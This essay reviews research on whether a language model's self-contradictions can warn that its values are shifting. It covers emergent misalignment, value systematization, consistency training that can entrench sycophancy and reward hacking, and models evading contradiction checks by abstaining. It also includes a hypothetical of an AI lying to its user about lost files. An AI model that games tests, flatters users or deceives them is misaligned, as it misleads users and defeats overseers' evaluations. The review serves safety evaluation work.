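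Another difficulty is that models can change quickly. In Park and colleagues' medical runs, malice appeared within 16 steps, and Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the misalignment from insecure code with 35 steps of training on secure code. Slower training would allow more tests before the change, but it might also remove much of the change itself. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the misalignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

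Finally, few of the experiments repeated their runs often enough to measure a lead reliably. Park and colleagues ran each of their six conditions once. Kaplan trained each model once for most doses, and twice only at 75% for Qwen and at 100% for both models. The work on trait monitoring had 24 dangerous runs, and a single one could have shown a lead, a delay or a tie.

A direct test would ask Kaplan's questions at frequent checkpoints. Asking thirty questions in six wordings, twice per wording, would produce 360 answers per checkpoint, or 72,000 for a run with 200 checkpoints. This would measure retest and paraphrase disagreement as well as the direction of the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million responses, so 72,000 is manageable, but estimating false alarms would take repeated runs and many times more answers.

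## Values that change while answers stay consistent

An evaluator who watches for rising contradictions will miss any change in values that leaves a model's answers equally or more consistent. For example, a model that moves from an even split on a question to answering "yes" 90% of the time contradicts itself less often. In Kaplan's experiments, step-by-step reasoning kept a model's answers uniform even when fine-tuning had changed how it answered without reasoning.

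### How resolving conflicts could change values

*Value systematization* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, describes a process in which values change because an agent becomes more coherent. The agent learns to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

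The process starts with separate values, which Ngo expects an AI to pick up and which are tied to whatever behaviour its training rewarded. People approve of some, such as honesty and obedience. They approve of others, such as gaining access to more tools, only in certain contexts, and they reward some by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it.

Separate values sometimes conflict. An agent with one rule against lying and another in favour of kindness has no way to decide what to do when only a lie would be kind. It can resolve the conflict by adopting a broader value that covers both rules and ranks the options. Ngo thinks the result depends on a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. Neural network training favours both, because it changes a network in small steps and tends towards simple solutions.

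Once the broader value is in place, the old ones may matter only as means to it. Ngo's example is a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Similarly, an AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. The result need not be bad, since an AI that valued obedience and human morality might combine them into a wish to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

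A commenter on the essay objects that an agent has no reason to make this switch. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake and discovers a simpler principle W that generates all three, it can use W as a shortcut, but it will still check its plans against X, Y and Z. When two values conflict, the agent can follow the stronger one. Another commenter suggests that an agent could add an exception to one of its rules. On either view, an agent can settle conflicts through reflection and keep its original values mostly intact.

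Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone may think it is right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever but wrong to push a person in front of it, and also believe that it makes no moral difference whether one uses a lever or one's own hands. Making these views consistent means changing at least one of them. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing has to change, but it doesn't show that the change will be large.

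The contradiction rate can't settle this dispute. For example, a hypothetical model starts with a strict rule against lying but breaks it in two of four cases. It could become consistent by applying the rule in every case, by adding an exception for small kindnesses, or by judging every lie by its effect on people's feelings.

| Question | Before | Strict rule | Exception | Feelings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
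| Is lying always wrong? | yes | yes | no | no |
| May a nurse lie to calm a dying patient? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| May a guest lie about enjoying a meal? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| May a manager lie about job cuts to keep staff cheerful? | no | no | no | yes |
| May an AI assistant lie about lost files to spare its user worry? | no | no | no | yes |
| Cases that contradict the rule | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
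| Answers changed | | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The contradiction rate falls from 50% to zero in all three outcomes. An evaluator who saw only that number couldn't tell whether the model had added a sensible exception or now approved of deceiving its user.

Ngo points out that an AI might go on behaving well after its values shift, because good behaviour now serves some other goal. A test would detect this only if it included a case where the old and new values would lead to different answers. He also suggests that an unfamiliar situation might trigger the whole shift, in which case earlier tests would have had nothing to detect. If the AI instead gradually applied a broader principle to more and more questions, its contradictions might well increase before they decreased.

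Ngo agrees that this is very speculative. The nearest example he could give in 2023 was grokking, which concerns skills rather than values. He expects AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because a large network has less need to conserve capacity. He also describes the opposite process, in which values narrow. An AI that values resources in general might end up valuing only money after training in which money is the only resource. Here too, the AI's values would change with no obvious reason for contradictions to increase.

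### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also raise consistency directly. In consistency training, a model learns to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated attempts, usually without being told which output is correct. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute.

| Method | What the model learns to reproduce |
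|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three of its own answers |
| Diverse decoding | The answer that a separate ranking model prefers, out of three generated in different ways |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that agree with its answer in at least one other format |
| Self-refinement | Its revision of its own draft |
| Self-rewarding | Its own answer, with its own score for that answer attached |
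| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Its answer to a neutral prompt, when the prompt contains a misleading cue |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Its internal activity on a neutral prompt, when the prompt contains a misleading cue |

The researchers fine-tuned each of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four failures: reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem), spurious correlation (relying on a misleading cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambience), and emergent misalignment. They then applied one of the seven methods and measured the failure again.

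| Failure | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but usually made sycophancy worse. Among the other five methods, self-refinement raised sycophancy by an average of 7.8 points and self-rewarding by 6.0.

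The result for reward hacking depends heavily on ACT and BCT, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. By the paper's counts, the other five methods together reduced it in only about 53% of runs. Of these five, diverse decoding and self-refinement reduced it in about three-quarters of their runs, so the remaining three must have increased it more often than not. By contrast, all seven methods increased sycophancy in most runs.

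These figures are failure rates, not counts of contradictions among value judgments, so the study doesn't show how much more consistent the models became. It does show that pressure towards consistency can move behaviour in either direction. As a side effect, the average score on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only for reward hacking could have missed the increase.

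### Why the starting behaviour matters

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. Majority voting, although not one of their seven methods, gives a simple illustration. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 80% of the time, and a trainer takes three answers to each prompt and teaches it the majority answer. The sycophantic answer wins with probability

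0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If the model cheats on tests 30% of the time, the same procedure lowers cheating to 21.6%. Retest disagreement falls in both cases, from 0.32 to 0.19 for sycophancy and from 0.42 to 0.34 for cheating. The training made sycophancy more common and cheating less common, but an evaluator who tracked disagreement would see an improvement in both.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy and reward hacking differ in this way. Africa and Mani found that sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing test cases or repeating a question to inflate a count. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts, their outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models, and a better test would measure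 how much one model's behaviour varies across attempts, then check whether that variation predicts the effect of training.

Other results suggest that picking the most consistent answer is only part of the mechanism. The researchers proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a failure more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it. But the failure rates of low-scoring and high-scoring answers usually differed by less than 10 points, too little to explain the large effects. Training on a single answer, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, by 22 points with self-rewarding and 17 points with self-confidence.

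To separate the two influences, they trained models on their own most likely answers without scoring or selecting them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8 points, while sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points). It seems that retraining on a model's own output can weaken a failure that appears only some of the time, while scoring and selecting answers makes sycophancy worse. The evidence about sycophancy is weaker, because only multi-view consistency differed from this control by a statistically significant amount.

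The effects of ACT and BCT also depend on how the model behaves before training. Irpan and colleagues (2025) found that these methods reduced sycophancy, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference between that result and their own to the starting models. An ordinary assistant usually answers a neutral prompt honestly, so learning to repeat that answer under pressure makes it more honest. Africa and Mani's models had already learned to be sycophantic, so even their answers to neutral prompts often showed sycophancy.

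Earlier training as an assistant also protected models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models trained only on raw text, but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the versions already trained as assistants. Developers of a finished assistant may therefore see much less of this problem. The failures were also artificial, and the 70-billion-parameter models had only one run per condition. In those runs, reward hacking seemed to increase instead. Even with these limits, the results show that the same pressure helped in some cases and did harm in others.

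### Concentration across model generations

If training makes models more consistent while also changing their values, successive releases might show both changes. *Do LLMs Have Values?* looks for this pattern by asking each of 106 models 150,000 value questions across 625 scenarios. It uses the answers to profile each model on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values, which range from power to benevolence, and compares the models with about 95,000 World Values Survey participants.

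The study treats each profile as a cloud of points instead of a single average, which makes it possible to separate concentration from direction. A cloud can shrink around the same centre, move without shrinking, or do both. For a single value measured on two model versions, with bell-shaped distributions, the study's measure of distance reduces to

distance² = (change in average)² + (change in spread)².

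Suppose a model's average score for benevolence falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and its spread falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, of which 80% is directional (from the change in average) and 20% is concentration (from the change in spread). If only the spread had fallen, the whole distance would be concentration.

The study uses this split to compare models with people, and finds that about 92% of the difference comes from the averages. It has weaker evidence for its claim that profiles grow more concentrated across generations, which relies on plots where the points for later GPT, Qwen and Llama models look closer together. The plots reduce ten dimensions to two, which doesn't reliably preserve how spread out the points were. The study's own measurements show no steady trend for GPT models.

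| Model | Spread of answers | Distance from the human average | Strongest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 | stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 | stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 | stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 | stimulation, hedonism, universalism |

GPT-5 had a wider spread than GPT-3.5-turbo. The spread may have narrowed earlier, since the plots start with GPT-2, but it didn't keep narrowing through these four models. Their distance from the human average hardly changed, but the list of strongest values did. Two models can be equally far from the human average in different directions, so a similar distance doesn't show that their values were stable.

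The comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, comes closer to what is needed to track value instability. In the plots for Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the tuned model's cloud is tighter than the original's and in a different place. This fits the idea that consistency and values can change together. But the study tested the models only before and after tuning, so it can't show whether contradictions rose along the way. Spread across scenarios also doesn't measure the contradiction rate, since a model can reasonably give different answers in different situations.

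### Avoiding contradictions by not answering

A model can also lower its contradiction rate without changing or clarifying any view, by declining to take a side. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, demonstrate this with logic problems. They gave four small open models a set of premises and asked two separate questions: whether a conclusion followed, and whether its opposite followed. If the probabilities of "yes" are p and q, the size of the contradiction is

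max(0, p + q − 1).

A model that says yes with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.4. Any model whose two probabilities add up to 1 or less, such as 0.4 and 0.3, scores zero, however badly it reasons.

The researchers counted a model as committed on a problem only if it favoured one side strongly enough. Across 204 problems, Qwen2.5-3B had an average contradiction score of 0.025, which would have put it first in a ranking by contradictions alone, but it committed on only 7.4% of them. TinyLlama-1.1B committed on 79.4% and contradicted itself to some degree on every problem.

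Saying no to both questions isn't always evasion, because some premises leave the matter open. Declining to take sides on values isn't always evasion either, since the developer may want the model to do so. This is hard for an evaluator to judge because a model's willingness to answer can change between versions, as it did when GPT-4 stopped answering most opinion questions in 2023.

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of related value questions and contradicts itself on 20. After an update, it declines 60 of the pairs, including 18 of those 20, and answers the rest as before. Its contradiction rate drops from 20% to 5% (2 of 40), although it hasn't resolved any of the conflicts. Reporting the share of pairs answered would reveal this, and so would comparing the two versions only on the 40 pairs both answered, where each contradicts itself on 2. Neither check shows what the model would do if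 a user pressed it for an answer on the other 60.

### Consistent choices that don't guide behaviour

A model that answers consistently may still not act on its answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting different policies. They fitted a score to each outcome, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The scores predicted choices left out of the fit with an average accuracy of 0.944, so the choices were highly consistent.

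The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which prompt had produced which.

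Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable advantage. Letting the models reason first made no difference on essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

The test could detect differences in writing quality. When a prompt stressed how important it was to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. When the prompt called the model world-class instead of skilled, its work won 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the model's work beat work written with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time.

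The result for harmful outcomes complicates the conclusion, because it means that consequences can affect how well a model works. Differences within the ranking may matter less than the difference between harmful and acceptable outcomes, and in three of the four domains the outcome in both prompts was saving lives. A model trained to do every task well is also unlikely to write a worse essay for a cause it ranks lower. Preferences may have more influence in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals.

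An update could change how a model behaves in its work while its choices between outcomes stay perfectly consistent. Contradictions among those choices could also increase without affecting anything users would notice. An evaluator who wants warning of changed behaviour therefore has to include some behaviour in the test, such as the advice the model gives or the requests it refuses.

### Inconsistency as a risk in itself

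Hägele and colleagues treat inconsistency as a danger whether or not a model's values change. An AI often can't undo its actions in the world, so one erratic decision can cause an accident even if the model would have decided well on most other attempts. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected. An operator would have reason to worry about that even if the answers were just as scattered a year later.

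They put each question to a fixed model at least 30 times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias here is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance (how much the answers scatter) divided by the total error. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety.

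Variance made up a larger share of error when models reasoned longer. Hard questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of error in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent whose actions have lasting effects can seldom do this.

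Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a goal. Larger networks learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. If advanced models work this way too, Ngo's worry that a model will single-mindedly pursue a simplified value is less likely to come true.

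This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise even as a model becomes more consistent.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

In this invented case, the newer model's answers vary half as much as the older model's, but its error-incoherence has doubled because bias fell even more. Error-incoherence can therefore rise while a model's answers disagree less.

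The measure also requires a correct answer, which many value questions don't have. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the replies varied. They studied fixed models at one moment, so their results can't show whether answers vary more before a model's values change. They also note that their tasks had well-specified goals. If developers train models towards the wrong goal, more capable ones could pursue it with little variance and a large bias.

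An evaluator could still borrow the split by replacing the correct answer with the model's own earlier answers. Suppose a model used to say "yes" to a question with probability p₀ and now does so with probability p. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the average squared distance between a new answer and p₀ is

(p − p₀)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the directional change and the second is half the retest disagreement. If p₀ was 0.9, the two terms change very differently as p falls.

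| Current probability of "yes" | Directional change | Scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

At 0.1 the scatter is back where it started, and only the directional term shows that the model has reversed its answer.
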